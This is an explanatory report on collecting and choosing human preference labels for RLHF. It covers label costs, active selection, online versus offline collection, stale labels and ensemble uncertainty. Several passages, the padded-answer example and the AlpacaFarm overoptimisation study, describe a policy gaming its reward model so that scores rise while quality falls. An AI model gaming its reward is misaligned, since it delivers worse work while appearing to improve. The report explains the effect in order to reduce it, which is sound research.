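# Choosing which comparisons to label in RLHF, and collecting them while the model trains

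## Preference comparisons, reward models and the cost of a label

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for training a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Developers first train a network to predict the next word across a very large body of text, then usually fine-tune it on example answers, and only then use RLHF. According to *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024), the method first became popular for simulated robots and Atari games, where people's preferences between demonstrated behaviours took the place of a missing reward function. Much of what people want from an assistant, such as humour, also has no formula that could serve as a reward function.

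The judgement is usually a comparison of two responses to the same prompt to decide which is better. People find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one, and Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives this as a core reason why such data works. The recorded choice is called the label. A person who makes the choice is an annotator, and an AI model that does the same job is a judge model.

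### From one comparison to a changed model

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, includes an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on many language models. The prompt is a question about who the South African president is. Flan-T5-XXL answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions change, so the reader should check a recent source. The annotator preferred GPT-4's answer.

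Training uses only the prompt, the winner and the loser from each comparison, though interfaces often collect more. Anthropic's early annotators marked their preference on an eight-point scale, but the developers reduced it to a win or loss before training on it. The training data also doesn't record why a response won, which could be its accuracy, a polite caveat or its length. The winning response may itself be wrong, only less so than the other.

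The PRISM responses came from two unrelated models. In RLHF, a developer would normally take both responses from the policy, which is the model being trained, or from a closely related model. Models write differently, and Lambert reports that labels on text like the policy's own, called on-policy data, matter a good deal for the result.

The developer then fits a reward model to the labels. This is typically a pretrained language model with its last layer swapped for one that outputs a single number, so that a prompt and a response go in and a score comes out. To connect scores with labels, nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons. If the two responses have scores r₁ and r₂, the probability that an annotator prefers response 1 is

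p = sigmoid(r₁ − r₂), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Only the reward gap, r₁ − r₂, enters the formula. Scores of 2 and 1 give the same probability as scores of 102 and 101, so a score means nothing by itself. Training looks for scores that make the recorded labels as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising

reward-model loss = −average of log sigmoid(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)),

where x is the prompt, y₁ the response the annotator preferred and y₂ the other one. For gaps of 0, 1 and 3 the numbers come out like this:

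| Reward gap | Chance that the higher-scored response wins | Loss if it wins | Loss if it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 3.05 |

At a gap of 0, the formula gives each response an equal chance of winning. At a gap of 1, the lower-scored response still wins more than a quarter of the time, and at a gap of 3 it wins about once in 21 comparisons. At that gap, a label favoring the higher-scored response hardly changes the reward model, but a label favoring the lower-scored one changes it a lot.

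The formula is convenient, but it is a strong assumption. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, call it common and successful but find it unclear why a model built for matches between players should suit responses, most of which are compared with very few others. Lambert objects more bluntly in *Lecture 8*, part of a course on the textbook, that preferences drift during labelling and depend on how the question is framed. They can also be circular, with A over B, B over C and C over A, which no set of scores can reproduce. The basic version also assumes that all annotators have the same preferences.

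The last step is to update the policy. The policy generates responses to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, often proximal policy optimization (PPO), makes high-scoring responses more likely. The algorithm maximises the average reward minus a penalty, which is β times the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the policy from a reference policy, usually the model before RLHF. This divergence measures how far the policy's distribution over responses has moved from the reference. Without the penalty, the policy can drift towards text that the reward model scores highly by mistake.

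No person looks at the responses during this step. The reward model extrapolates from the labels it has, and Chaudhari and colleagues warn that with so little feedback it will assign wrong rewards to inputs unlike those it learned from. Choosing which comparisons to label therefore partly determines where the reward model will be reliable.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) takes a shorter route. For any given reward, the best policy under the penalised objective has a known form: the reference probability of a response, multiplied by e^(reward/β) and rescaled. Solving that for the reward gives β times the log of the ratio between the two policies' probabilities, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Both responses in a comparison share a prompt, so the extra term cancels from the gap. Putting the result into the Bradley-Terry formula gives

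DPO loss = −average of log sigmoid(β · [log(π(y₁|x) / π₀(y₁|x)) − log(π(y₂|x) / π₀(y₂|x))]),

with π the policy and π₀ the reference. Before training the two are identical, both logs are zero, and every comparison starts at an implied gap of 0. Suppose β is 0.1 and training doubles the probability of the preferred response while halving that of the other. The implied gap is then about 0.14.

DPO keeps the Bradley-Terry assumption but uses no separate reward model or reinforcement learning. In its plain form, it also generates no new responses during training, so the policy learns only from those already in the labelled comparisons. Without a separate reward model, a developer who wants to estimate what the policy would learn from an unlabelled comparison has to use the policy's own probabilities or an extra model.

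### What a label costs

Estimates for one human comparison range from ten cents to more than ten dollars. Lambert puts the 2026 figure at about $1 or more, in some cases above $10 per prompt, against less than a cent for a judge model. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) compares human and machine labels at equal budgets, using a price of $1.30 per human comparison. That price is based on a crowdwork project reported in 2022, which cost at least $60,000 for roughly 39,000 to 45,000 samples. The paper's machine-made comparisons cost $0.0102 each for helpfulness and $0.0194 for summarization, including the cost of writing the conversations. The $1.30 figure is old, and probably low because it covers only annotators' labour.

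At the cheap end, *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes how a large preference dataset was built, reports a cost of $0.10 to $0.70 per comparison. Some of the annotators were unpaid co-authors, so a buyer should not expect that price.

Most of the variation in the cost of a label comes from how long the work takes and who does it. In *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), 21 evaluators took 56 to 57 seconds on average to record a judgement without explaining it. Having them explain their reasoning aloud brought the total to about six minutes an item. Harder material is slow even without explanations. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), annotators needed 419 seconds to say which of two long responses to a deliberately difficult query they preferred. Experts also charge more for their time. According to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models*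 (2026), recruiters were advertising $400 an hour for attorneys in October 2026. At that rate, 419 seconds costs about $47. This is a rough indication of scale rather than a market price for a label, because the advertised work is model training in general.

Labels also take time to collect. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports that fewer than twenty annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week over roughly nine months. At that pace, 100,000 labels take 33 to 50 weeks. Vendors are faster but less flexible. Lambert describes a smaller contract, around $500,000, with weekly deliveries over six weeks. Buyers must book annotators for popular subjects such as mathematics and coding weeks ahead, and can't easily postpone if their model isn't ready. They hope to see the model improve by week four or five. Labels that can't go straight into a working training pipeline tend to go stale because the policy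 has since changed.

Labels also have to be checked, and buyers discard a larger share of the early batches than of the later ones, as annotators gain experience and the instructions become clearer. Even careful people disagree. *Human or Synthetic?* reports that when two of its authors independently labelled the same 50 comparisons for each task, they agreed on 80% for helpfulness and only 60% for summarization, where chance agreement would be about 50%. Fifty is a small sample, but Banerjee and colleagues also cite 63% agreement in Anthropic's early helpfulness data. The usual remedy is to have several people label each comparison. Three annotators raise the cost of a comparison from $1.30 to $3.90, and if a quarter of the comparisons are then discarded, each usable one costs $5.20.

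Judge models are much cheaper than human labelers, but Lambert's rule of thumb is that their labels have little noise and more systematic bias, while human labels are noisy with little systematic bias. Leading laboratories still pay for human data and treat it as a competitive advantage.

### When, from whom, and which

A developer with a labelling budget has three decisions to make, and it is easy to run them together.

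A developer must decide when to collect comparisons, where the feedback comes from, and which comparisons to label. Collection can happen once before training (offline), in rounds between retrainings (periodic), or continuously while the model changes (online). The feedback can come from annotators, judge models, or production signals, which are the ratings, messages and actions of people using a deployed product. To choose which comparisons to label, the developer either draws at random from a candidate pool of prompts and responses or applies a selection rule, a procedure that ranks unlabelled comparisons by how useful their labels should be.

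The timing of label collection and the method of choosing comparisons can vary independently. A team can collect labels online and still pick comparisons at random, or apply an elaborate selection rule once to a fixed archive before any training. The distinction matters most when interpreting experiments. If a new system that collects labels continuously and selects comparisons cleverly beats an old one that did neither, the result doesn't show that the selection helped.

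The choice of comparison and the choice of annotator sometimes interact. Liu and colleagues describe methods that make both choices together, on the reasoning that a label is more useful when it comes from someone who knows the subject.

### Choosing before labelling, filtering after it

In machine learning, selective labelling is called active learning. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) defines it as picking the most informative samples to label in order to cut annotation costs. It saves money only if the selection comes before the labelling. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) built a pipeline that uses uncertainty estimates to choose which responses to annotate, so nobody pays to label the rest.

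Filtering happens after labelling, when a developer throws out or corrects badly labelled comparisons. Much of *Skywork-Reward-V2* is filtering. Two reward models score a vast pool of labelled comparisons, and the pipeline keeps the labels that match both models' scores and flips those that contradict them. In a check against human judgement, people agreed with 86% of the kept labels and 92% of the flipped ones. Filtering can improve a dataset, but it can't recover what the labels cost.

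Suppose there are 10,000 candidate comparisons, each costing $1.30 to label, and 2,000 will be used for training. Choosing the 2,000 before labelling costs $2,600, while labelling all 10,000 and keeping the best 2,000 costs $13,000. The training set is the same size in both cases, and a paper could describe either as reaching full performance on a fifth of the data. The advantage of filtering after labelling is that it can use the labels, for example to remove apparent mis-clicks.

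Some systems both filter labeled comparisons and choose which ones to label, so the distinction depends on which labels are meant. The *Skywork-Reward-V2* pool came with cheap labels, so cleaning it was filtering. But an earlier stage of the pipeline used the reward model's errors to choose which comparisons would receive scarce human attention.

### The case for selective labelling

The argument for choosing comparisons with care has four premises, and it needs all of them.

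1. Comparisons differ in how much their labels are worth.
2. A developer can estimate that worth before paying for the label.
3. Making the estimate costs less than the labels it saves.
4. The gain carries through to the final policy.

*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) starts from the intuition that "not all pairs of responses are equally important". The Bradley-Terry model gives this intuition a mathematical basis. Under the model, the Fisher information in a label (how far it can be expected to narrow down the reward model's parameters) is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability that one response is preferred to the other. That product is 0.25 at a reward gap of 0, about 0.20 at 1 and about 0.05 at 3. *Machine Learning from Human Preferences*, a Stanford course, concludes that near-even comparisons carry the most information and clear wins carry very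 little. The survey by Liu and colleagues also includes the difference between the two responses in the features that the reward model uses. Two almost identical responses would split annotators evenly, but labeling them would provide almost no information. If comparisons do vary in value like this, random sampling spends part of the budget on labels that change little, as Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025) argue in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*.

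The value is hard to estimate beforehand because p depends on the true reward gap, which the label is meant to help estimate. A selection rule has to rely on the current model's output, such as a predicted gap or a measure of the prediction's uncertainty. The survey's general method is to score every candidate this way, send the highest-scoring one to an annotator, update the model and repeat.

The estimate pays for itself if it costs less than the labels it saves, though the figures needed to check this can be hard to get. Suppose selection would halve a purchase of 10,000 human labels at $1.30 each, saving $6,500. If it requires generating and scoring 100,000 candidates at a cent each, that costs $1,000, leaving a net saving of $5,500 before counting engineers' time or the wait between rounds. With machine labels at $0.0102 each, the same halving would save only $51, far less than the $1,000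 spent on generating and scoring candidates.

The premise about the final policy concerns how closely the labels relate to the quality of that policy. Selection rules mostly aim to improve the reward model, which researchers often judge by how well it predicts held-out labels. Lambert calls this accuracy "a proxy for a proxy" because developers train the reward model to classify preferences, but what they want is a good policy. A reward model might improve on the comparisons a rule selected without improving the policy, for instance because the policy rarely writes responses of that kind.

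## Collecting labels while the model trains

A policy's responses change as it trains, so labels collected before training cover responses that may look little like those it produces a month later. Collecting labels during training keeps them closer to the policy's current responses, but it requires waiting, repeated retraining and a lot of record-keeping.

### One budget on three schedules

Suppose a developer can pay for 10,000 labels. Under offline collection, the starting policy writes the responses for all 10,000 comparisons, and training begins after all the labels are collected. Under periodic collection in ten rounds, the starting policy writes the responses for only the first 1,000 comparisons. The developer trains a reward model and a new policy on those labels, the new policy writes the responses for the next 1,000, and the cycle repeats. Under online collection in batches of 64,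 the developer updates the reward model and the policy slightly after every batch, about 156 times.

| Schedule | Batches | Policy that writes comparison 5,001 | Comparisons processed if every batch means refitting the reward model from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | 1 of 10,000 | The starting policy | 10,000 |
| Periodic | 10 of 1,000 | The policy after 5 retrainings | 55,000 |
| Online | About 156 of 64 | The policy after 78 small updates | About 784,000 |

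Refitting the reward model to all the labels so far is manageable with ten rounds, but with 156 batches it would take about 78 times as much reward-model training as the offline schedule. Online collection therefore uses small updates instead. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) use batches of 64 and similarly note that retraining more often gives better policies but eventually takes too much computation.

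Researchers use "online" to mean several things. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, use it for roughly weekly rounds, each with a newly trained model, which this report calls periodic collection. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) distinguishes updating after large batches from updating after every comparison. Many experiments also count training as online when a fixed reward model scores the policy's new responses, but these experiments don't test the effect of new labels because nobody collects any.

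### Why an old reward model misjudges a new policy

Suppose the starting policy often stops too early, so annotators usually prefer the longer of two answers. A reward model can fit those labels well by rewarding length. Reinforcement learning then makes the answers longer, until they are all complete and any further length is padding. The score keeps rising anyway, because the old labels cover only shorter responses and so include no examples of annotators rejecting this padding.

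Any property that correlated with quality in the early responses can mislead the reward model in this way. Chaudhari and colleagues add that most of the starting policy's outputs deserve low rewards, so the reward model has few good examples for calibrating its high scores. Training pushes the policy towards responses that get those high scores.

In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024), Tang, Guo and colleagues fitted a preference model, which does the job of a reward model, to a fixed set of comparisons and trained a policy against it. As the policy moved away from the original data, the preference model became less accurate at judging the policy's responses, measured against the choices of a much larger model that stood in for annotators. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its chat models, gives the same problem as the reason for collecting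 new labels on the latest model before each round of tuning.

A fresh label can correct the error quickly. Suppose the new policy writes one padded answer and one concise answer, and the reward model scores the padded one 3 points higher. If the annotator picks the concise one, that single label changes the reward model a lot. But this only works if the two responses differ in the relevant way. If both are equally padded, the padding cancels out of the reward gap and the label provides no information about it.

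RLHF tends to make a policy's responses less varied. Bai and colleagues partly addressed this by giving annotators several snapshots of the policy at once. Meta drew the two responses in each comparison from different model variants and varied the temperature, which controls how random the sampling is.

Old labels are still sound judgements of the texts that annotators saw, so most pipelines keep them. But as the policy changes, they cover less and less of what it writes.

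### One round of a running pipeline

Consider a team five rounds into the periodic schedule, with version 5 of its policy in use. Round six might go like this:

1. The team draws prompts from its candidate pool. Meta had annotators write their own.
2. Version 5 writes responses to each prompt, perhaps with some from version 4 for variety.
3. Each comparison enters a queue with a record of which version wrote each response, the sampling settings, the date and the edition of the labelling instructions in force.
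4. Labels come back over hours or days, and not in the order in which the comparisons went out.
5. The team sets some new labels aside for testing and refits the reward model to the rest together with the old ones. Meta held back 1,000 from each batch.
6. Reinforcement learning against the new reward model produces a candidate for version 6.
7. The team compares the candidate with version 5 on fixed prompts, including skills that the new labels hardly touch.
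8. If the candidate passes, the team releases it and uses it to write the next round's responses. If not, version 5 stays in place with its own reward model, and the new labels remain available for another attempt.

The separate test sets from step 5 are worth keeping because accuracy on the newest batch shows whether the reward model still works on what the policy writes now, and accuracy on older batches shows whether it has forgotten anything. Accuracy can also fall from one batch to the next when the reward model isn't out of date. Bai and colleagues tested their final preference model on comparisons from their initial models, from models that had picked the best of several samples, and from their RLHF models. Its accuracy was 74%, 70% and 67%, respectively. The preference model had trained on all three kinds of data, so staleness doesn't explain the fall. They think accuracy fell because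 better responses are harder to tell apart.

### Late labels and old data

The age of a label matters mainly in model versions rather than hours. At 2,500 labels a week, about the pace of *Skywork-Reward-V2*, a team that updates the model after every 64 labels goes through about 39 versions a week, so a label that takes two days to come back is about 11 versions old. Under the periodic schedule, a two-day delay does not make a label outdated, because the policy that writes the responses stays fixed until the round closes, but the team has to wait.

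The team can use the version tag on each response to decide what to do with a late label. Fitting a reward model to it is straightforward, since the loss depends only on the two texts and the choice between them. Using it to update the policy directly is more doubtful. With DPO, an old comparison changes the probabilities of two texts that the policy may no longer generate, and this may do little to improve the ones it generates now.

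*Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026), which deals with reasoning models, warns that discarding everything past a certain age can reject too many of the harder problems, because their long answers take longer to generate. It instead counts all the time a finished response spends waiting, but discounts the time spent generating it according to how far the policy has drifted on the text already written. Annotators are also slower on difficult material, so a strict age limit on human labels would probably remove too many of the hard comparisons too.

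Old data also protects skills that the latest round neglects. Meta trained the third RLHF version of Llama 2 only on the best samples from the second, and the model got worse at composing rhyming lines. For later versions, Meta included top samples from all earlier ones and reports that this fixed the problem, but gives no figures. This reuse is called replay, and it can apply to labels as well as responses. Meta saw no harm from open-source comparisons, so it kept them in its reward-model data alongside 1.4 million of its own. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) formalizes the practice in a procedure where every round learns from the original offline data plus all the labels collected since.

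### Generating and training at the same time

Responses can arrive late, just as labels can. In ordinary synchronous training, each update waits until the policy has finished every response in the batch, so one long answer holds up all the hardware. Lambert notes that generation has become a much bigger bottleneck with reasoning models, whose answers run from 10,000 to 100,000 tokens (word fragments).

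Asynchronous training removes the wait. In the system that *Asynchronous LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes, many workers generate responses, each with whatever copy of the policy it holds when it starts. Once the responses have scores, the worker puts them in a shared buffer, tagged with the policy version. A separate process takes finished responses from the buffer, updates the policy and publishes the new version while generation continues. A single training batch can therefore mix responses of several ages. Developers usually set a limit, which *DORA* (2026) writes as

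v(current policy) − v(policy that wrote the response) ≤ K,

where v is the version number. With K = 4, version 20 can learn from responses by version 16 or later. A tighter limit keeps the data fresher but makes some of the hardware wait again.

How stale responses can get before training suffers depends heavily on the training method. *GAC* (2026) tested group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a relative of PPO, on responses up to 32 updates old. Plain GRPO got worse as the responses aged and collapsed at 32 updates. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the paper's corrected method averaged 53.7% on reasoning benchmarks at 16 updates, against 53.8% for synchronous training. *COPC* (2026) reports stable training at a lag of 64 updates and 1.7 times the speed of synchronous PPO. Most of the other asynchronous methods it tested on search tasks collapsed late in training. A simpler precaution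 is to lower the learning rate. In *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* (2026), Llama models became unstable at a roughly constant product of staleness and learning rate, so doubling the lag meant halving the learning rate.

These results concern the age of the responses that the policy learns from, not the age of the labels used to train the reward model. Even a fully synchronous system can use a reward model whose newest label is six weeks old, so none of these results shows that a pipeline can do without fresh human labels.

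### Weekly rounds at Anthropic and Meta

The best-documented examples of periodic collection are from 2022 and 2023. At Anthropic, Bai and colleagues trained the best policy they could, had crowdworkers compare its responses, and mixed the new labels with the old ones. They then trained new preference models on the combined data and used them to train new policies. They repeated this about once a week. They believed their preference models were unreliable at comparing good responses because they had too little data on them, and they hoped to collect more this way.

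Crowdworkers clearly preferred the resulting model to one trained on the original dataset alone. Bai and colleagues point out that this comparison wasn't fair, because the newer model had about 20% more data and better training settings. They therefore trained two policies with the same settings, each on about 44,000 comparisons. One policy's comparisons were all of responses by the early models, while the other's included about 15,000 each from the early models, the best-of-several models and the RLHF models. Crowdworkers again preferred the policy with the newer data.

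This is good evidence that the source of the responses matters when the number of labels is fixed, and people both provided the labels and judged the results. But the evidence comes from a single pair of runs and covers only helpfulness, and a third of the mixture came from the best-of-several models rather than RLHF models. It also can't show whether weekly rounds are better than monthly or daily ones.

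Meta also collected labels in weekly batches, and trained five successive RLHF versions of Llama 2 as the labels came in. Its reward models improved with more data and were still improving at the end. The Llama 2 paper doesn't compare this with collecting the same number of labels at the start, so the gain could come from having more labels as much as from labelling the outputs of newer versions.

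Evidence about current practice is less direct. The vendor contract in Lambert's textbook specifies weekly deliveries over six weeks, which would suit the same kind of schedule. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) still describes the data for standard DPO as typically fixed in advance, because human feedback is slow and expensive. Faster cycles tend to avoid paid annotators. Asghari and colleagues simulated their annotators, and the coding company Cursor runs a cycle of about five hours using signals from its users.

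### Four rounds in AlpacaFarm

Repeating the cycle raises design questions, such as what to do with the earlier rounds' labels and which policy to start from. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) studied these questions in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, using AlpacaFarm, a set of instructions and models for simulating human feedback. Overoptimisation means that the policy's score keeps rising while the true quality of its responses levels off or falls, as happened with the padded answers above.

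Their policy had 410 million parameters and their main reward models had 70 million. A 7-billion-parameter reward model stood in for the annotators, and its scores also served as the measure of true quality, or gold score. In each of four rounds, the latest policy responded to 1,000 instructions and the large model labelled the response pairs. The researchers then trained a new reward model and ran 6,000 steps of PPO. They ran nearly every set-up with eight random seeds.

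After one round, the policy overoptimised badly. The gold score dropped below zero once the policy's KL divergence from the starting policy passed about 200. By the fourth round, the gold score stayed positive even at high divergence, provided each round restarted training from the original fine-tuned policy. Most of the improvement came by the third round, and some overoptimisation remained in every set-up.

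Pooling the labels from all rounds worked best, especially at divergences between 50 and 200. This is partly because the pooled reward model had 4,000 labels in round four, while the alternatives had 1,000. But a reward model fitted only to the newest 1,000 labels also prevented the collapse, even though it had no more training data than the first round's. Newer labels therefore seem to help even without a larger training set, although reaching the fourth batch still required collecting 4,000 labels in total. Wolf and colleagues didn't test 4,000 labels from the starting policy, which is the comparison someone buying labels would most want to see.

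The choice of starting policy mattered even more. Restarting from the original fine-tuned policy in every round was the most reliable. Continuing from the previous round's policy was the worst. The policy overoptimised early and never recovered, and its average gold score stayed at or below zero in rounds three and four. Starting from a blend of the previous round's initial and final weights gave steady improvement, but the worst runs still didn't recover. Training with a better reward model doesn't easily undo the effects of training with a bad one, especially once the policy's responses have lost their variety.

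Restarting discards useful training as well as harmful training, and Wolf and colleagues suspect that blending might catch up over more rounds or with larger reward models. Their models were also tiny by current standards, and the simulated annotator's preferences never changed. Still, pooling labels and restarting is an established combination. Bai and colleagues used it in their weekly rounds, and *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) used it to train agents that built towers on request. Restarting is harder with online collection, which makes many small updates to one policy and has no natural point at which to start again. A team that collects labels online needs saved versions of the policy and a test that detects problems early.

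### The case for staying offline

A developer might not need to collect labels while the model trains. If the first batch already contains the kinds of response that a good policy would write, a property theorists call coverage, the developer could buy every label at once and skip the queue, the tags and the retraining.

Kim and colleagues work out how much it matters. They measure coverage with a number C, which is large when the policy that writes the responses rarely varies them in ways that matter for the ideal policy. Let ε be the error that the developer will accept, and R a bound on how far the ideal policy can be from the starting one. Leaving out constants and minor factors, the number of labels needed grows as

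- C / ε² for offline collection, in the worst case;
- the larger of R² / ε² and C · ln(R/ε) for repeated rounds of DPO on the current policy's responses.

With C = 1,000, ε = 0.1 and R = 5, the offline expression gives 100,000 and the repeated one about 3,900. If C is 10 instead, they give 1,000 and 2,500, so repeated rounds no longer have an advantage. The proof assumes annotators who follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly and a much simpler policy than a real language model, so these figures show how the number of labels needed grows, not how many to buy. But they do support the objection that offline collection is fine with good enough coverage.

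In this theory, repeated rounds help because each one brings the policy closer to the ideal, and the new policy's responses make the next labels more informative. Each round must be large enough, roughly on the scale of C, so splitting a budget into ever smaller batches eventually means the theory no longer guarantees this improvement. Kim and colleagues also describe a compromise that takes half the data from the current policy and half from a fixed set of responses designed in advance to cover the important differences. In theory, two rounds are then enough. Shi, Zhou and Du (2025), in *The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization*, add that drawing both responses from the current policy isn't always the fastest way to learn. In their idealised analysis, ordinary on-policy DPO has no better order of convergence than offline DPO, while a sampler that pairs responses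 made more likely by training with ones made less likely converges much faster.

Experiments have mostly favoured online training, but they need careful reading. Tang and colleagues used the same labelled comparisons to train an offline and an online policy. The offline policy learned from them directly, while the online policy learned from its own new responses, labelled by a preference model fitted to those comparisons. At the same divergence from the starting policy, the online policy generally won more often on all four datasets. To test whether coverage explained this, the researchers shuffled everything the online run had generated and trained an offline policy on it. This hardly helped on three datasets, even though the coverage was identical, but it closed much of the gap on the fourth, from Chatbot Arena. Shuffling the data only lightly did no harm, which suggests that slightly stale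 responses are acceptable.

Tang and colleagues concluded that it is important for the policy to learn from its own current responses. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, found this hard to reconcile with information theory, because a reward model fitted to old labels can't add human judgement that those labels lacked, however many new responses it scores. They proved that under ideal conditions, where policies and reward models can express the same preferences, online and offline training produce the same policy.

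The gap also appeared in practice. On a summarization task, they trained the offline and online versions with DPO, using the same data and settings. In the online version, the policy generated 25 summaries per prompt and learned from the ones the reward model scored highest and lowest. The online version performed better. Giving it nearly three times as many prompts barely helped, so extra samples didn't seem to be the reason. They favour the explanation that judging a summary is simpler than writing one, so a reward model learns more from the same labels than a policy does.

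Someone with a labelling budget may be able to get much of the advantage of "online" training without buying new labels, by fitting a reward model to the offline ones and using it to score what the policy generates. To be worth buying, new labels have to improve on this method, not just on plain offline DPO. The direct evidence that they do comes from Anthropic's controlled comparison and the simulated rounds of Wolf and colleagues. Both support collecting labels in a handful of rounds rather than one, but neither provides much evidence about going from a handful to hundreds.

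Coverage is also hard to judge in advance, because it depends on responses that no policy has written yet, but it is easier to check after the first round. A team could have annotators label 800 comparisons from the new policy, for about $1,040 at $1.30 each, and test the old reward model on half of them. At an accuracy near 70%, the standard error on those 400 comparisons is about 2.3 percentage points. If accuracy has dropped, the team can add the other half to the training data, refit the reward model, and test again. An improvement would suggest that the old labels were stale. If accuracy doesn't improve, the new comparisons may simply be harder, or 400 labels may be too few to help.

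## Uncertainty a label can remove and disagreement it cannot

A reward model can fail to predict a label because it has learned from too few similar comparisons. This is epistemic uncertainty, and more labels reduce it. The model can also fail because people disagree about the comparison, either because they want different things or because the responses are equally good. This disagreement is irreducible, and statisticians call it aleatoric uncertainty. A developer wants to spend the budget where labels will reduce epistemic uncertainty, but a single predicted probability doesn't distinguish the two kinds.

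### What a prediction of 50% leaves out

*Epistemic Neural Networks* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a network that predicts whether a random person would call a drawing a rabbit or a duck. If it gives each answer a probability of 0.5, the drawing may be truly ambiguous, or the network may need more training to settle on one answer. A reward gap of 0 can also have either cause. An untrained reward model that scores every response 0 predicts 50% for every comparison, and a very good one predicts 50% for two equally good responses.

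A developer can tell these cases apart by training several reward models on the same labels. Suppose ten models each predict the probability that response 1 wins. They might all predict 0.5, a coin toss, or five might predict 0.9 and five 0.1. The average is 0.5 either way, but in the second case each model is fairly confident, and half favor response 1 while half favor response 2.

Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, put a number on this difference:

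expected information gain = H(average prediction) − average of H(each prediction),

where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). H is the entropy of a prediction in bits, which is 1 for a fair coin and 0 for a certainty.

| Ensemble | Average prediction | Entropy of the average | Average entropy | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All predict 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
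| Half predict 0.9, half 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 bit | 0.47 bits | 0.53 bits |
| All predict 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.47 bits | 0.47 bits | 0 bits |

To see where the 0.53 bits come from, suppose all ten models are equally plausible and a label then favours response 1. Bayes' rule makes the five models that predicted 0.9 nine times as plausible as the others, so their weighted average prediction, taken over all ten, rises from 0.5 to 0.82. In the united ensemble, every model predicted the label equally well, so the average stays at 0.5. If further labels on the comparison kept splitting evenly between the two responses, retraining would move the split models towards 0.5 too, and the expected gain would fall to 0.

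Houlsby and colleagues wanted to choose the label that would most reduce uncertainty about a model's parameters. Calculating this reduction directly requires updating the model for every candidate and every possible answer. A label carries as much information about the parameters as the parameters carry about the label, so they could avoid those updates and use the entropies of the predicted labels instead. They called the measure Bayesian active learning by disagreement (BALD) and extended it to pairwise comparisons. They also warned against using only the entropy of the average prediction, because a learner that does so can keep selecting inherently noisy cases.

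Many systems instead use the variance of the predicted probabilities, which is 0 for the united ensemble and 0.16 for the split one. Neither measure accounts for which predictions the developer will need. *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (2023) objects that BALD can favor labels that reveal a lot about the parameters without improving the predictions that matter. For instance, an ensemble might be split over responses in a style that the policy never uses.

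### Ensembles and their early tests

These calculations are only as good as the models that make the predictions. To build an ensemble, a developer usually copies a pretrained model several times, gives each copy a new random output layer, and trains the copies on the labels, perhaps using a different random sample for each. The copies' predictions should agree where the labels are enough to determine the answer and differ elsewhere.

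The spread of the copies' raw scores can overstate their disagreement. Only the gap between two responses' rewards affects a prediction, so two copies can make the same prediction even if one scores both responses 100 points higher than the other does. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for estimating reward uncertainty, adds a training penalty that keeps each copy's scores centred on zero, and notes that developers often overlook this step.

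*Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) puts the memory and training time of a full ensemble at about three times those of a single model. Melikidze and colleagues use a less demanding version that keeps one pretrained model frozen and trains several small networks, called heads, on its output.

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, chose comparisons this way for simulated robots and Atari games. People compared one- to two-second clips of behaviour. The researchers trained three reward models, drew ten times as many pairs of clips as they needed, and sent people the pairs on which the models' predictions varied most. They tested this method against picking pairs at random, using 700 simulated labels per run on the robotics tasks and 5,500 on the games. On some tasks, choosing by disagreement gave worse results than choosing at random. They described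 their measure as a crude approximation to the value of a label.

Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, summarise those results as a gain on about three-quarters of the tasks. *Active Reward Modelling for Agent Alignment*, a master's thesis on the mixed results, concluded that the benefit depends heavily on the environment and the task. *LEMUR* (2026) reports a modest gain in simulated control tasks from choosing the most uncertain pairs, again from a pool ten times larger than needed. Timing also mattered. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the labels at the start, the Pong player sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any.

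Gleave and Irving tested ensembles on people's choices between summaries of Reddit posts. Choosing the comparison with the most ensemble disagreement from 16 random candidates gave no significant improvement over choosing at random. One possible reason was that the ensemble's disagreement didn't show where its predictions were wrong. They couldn't check this against human labels because a single label doesn't show how people in general would split.

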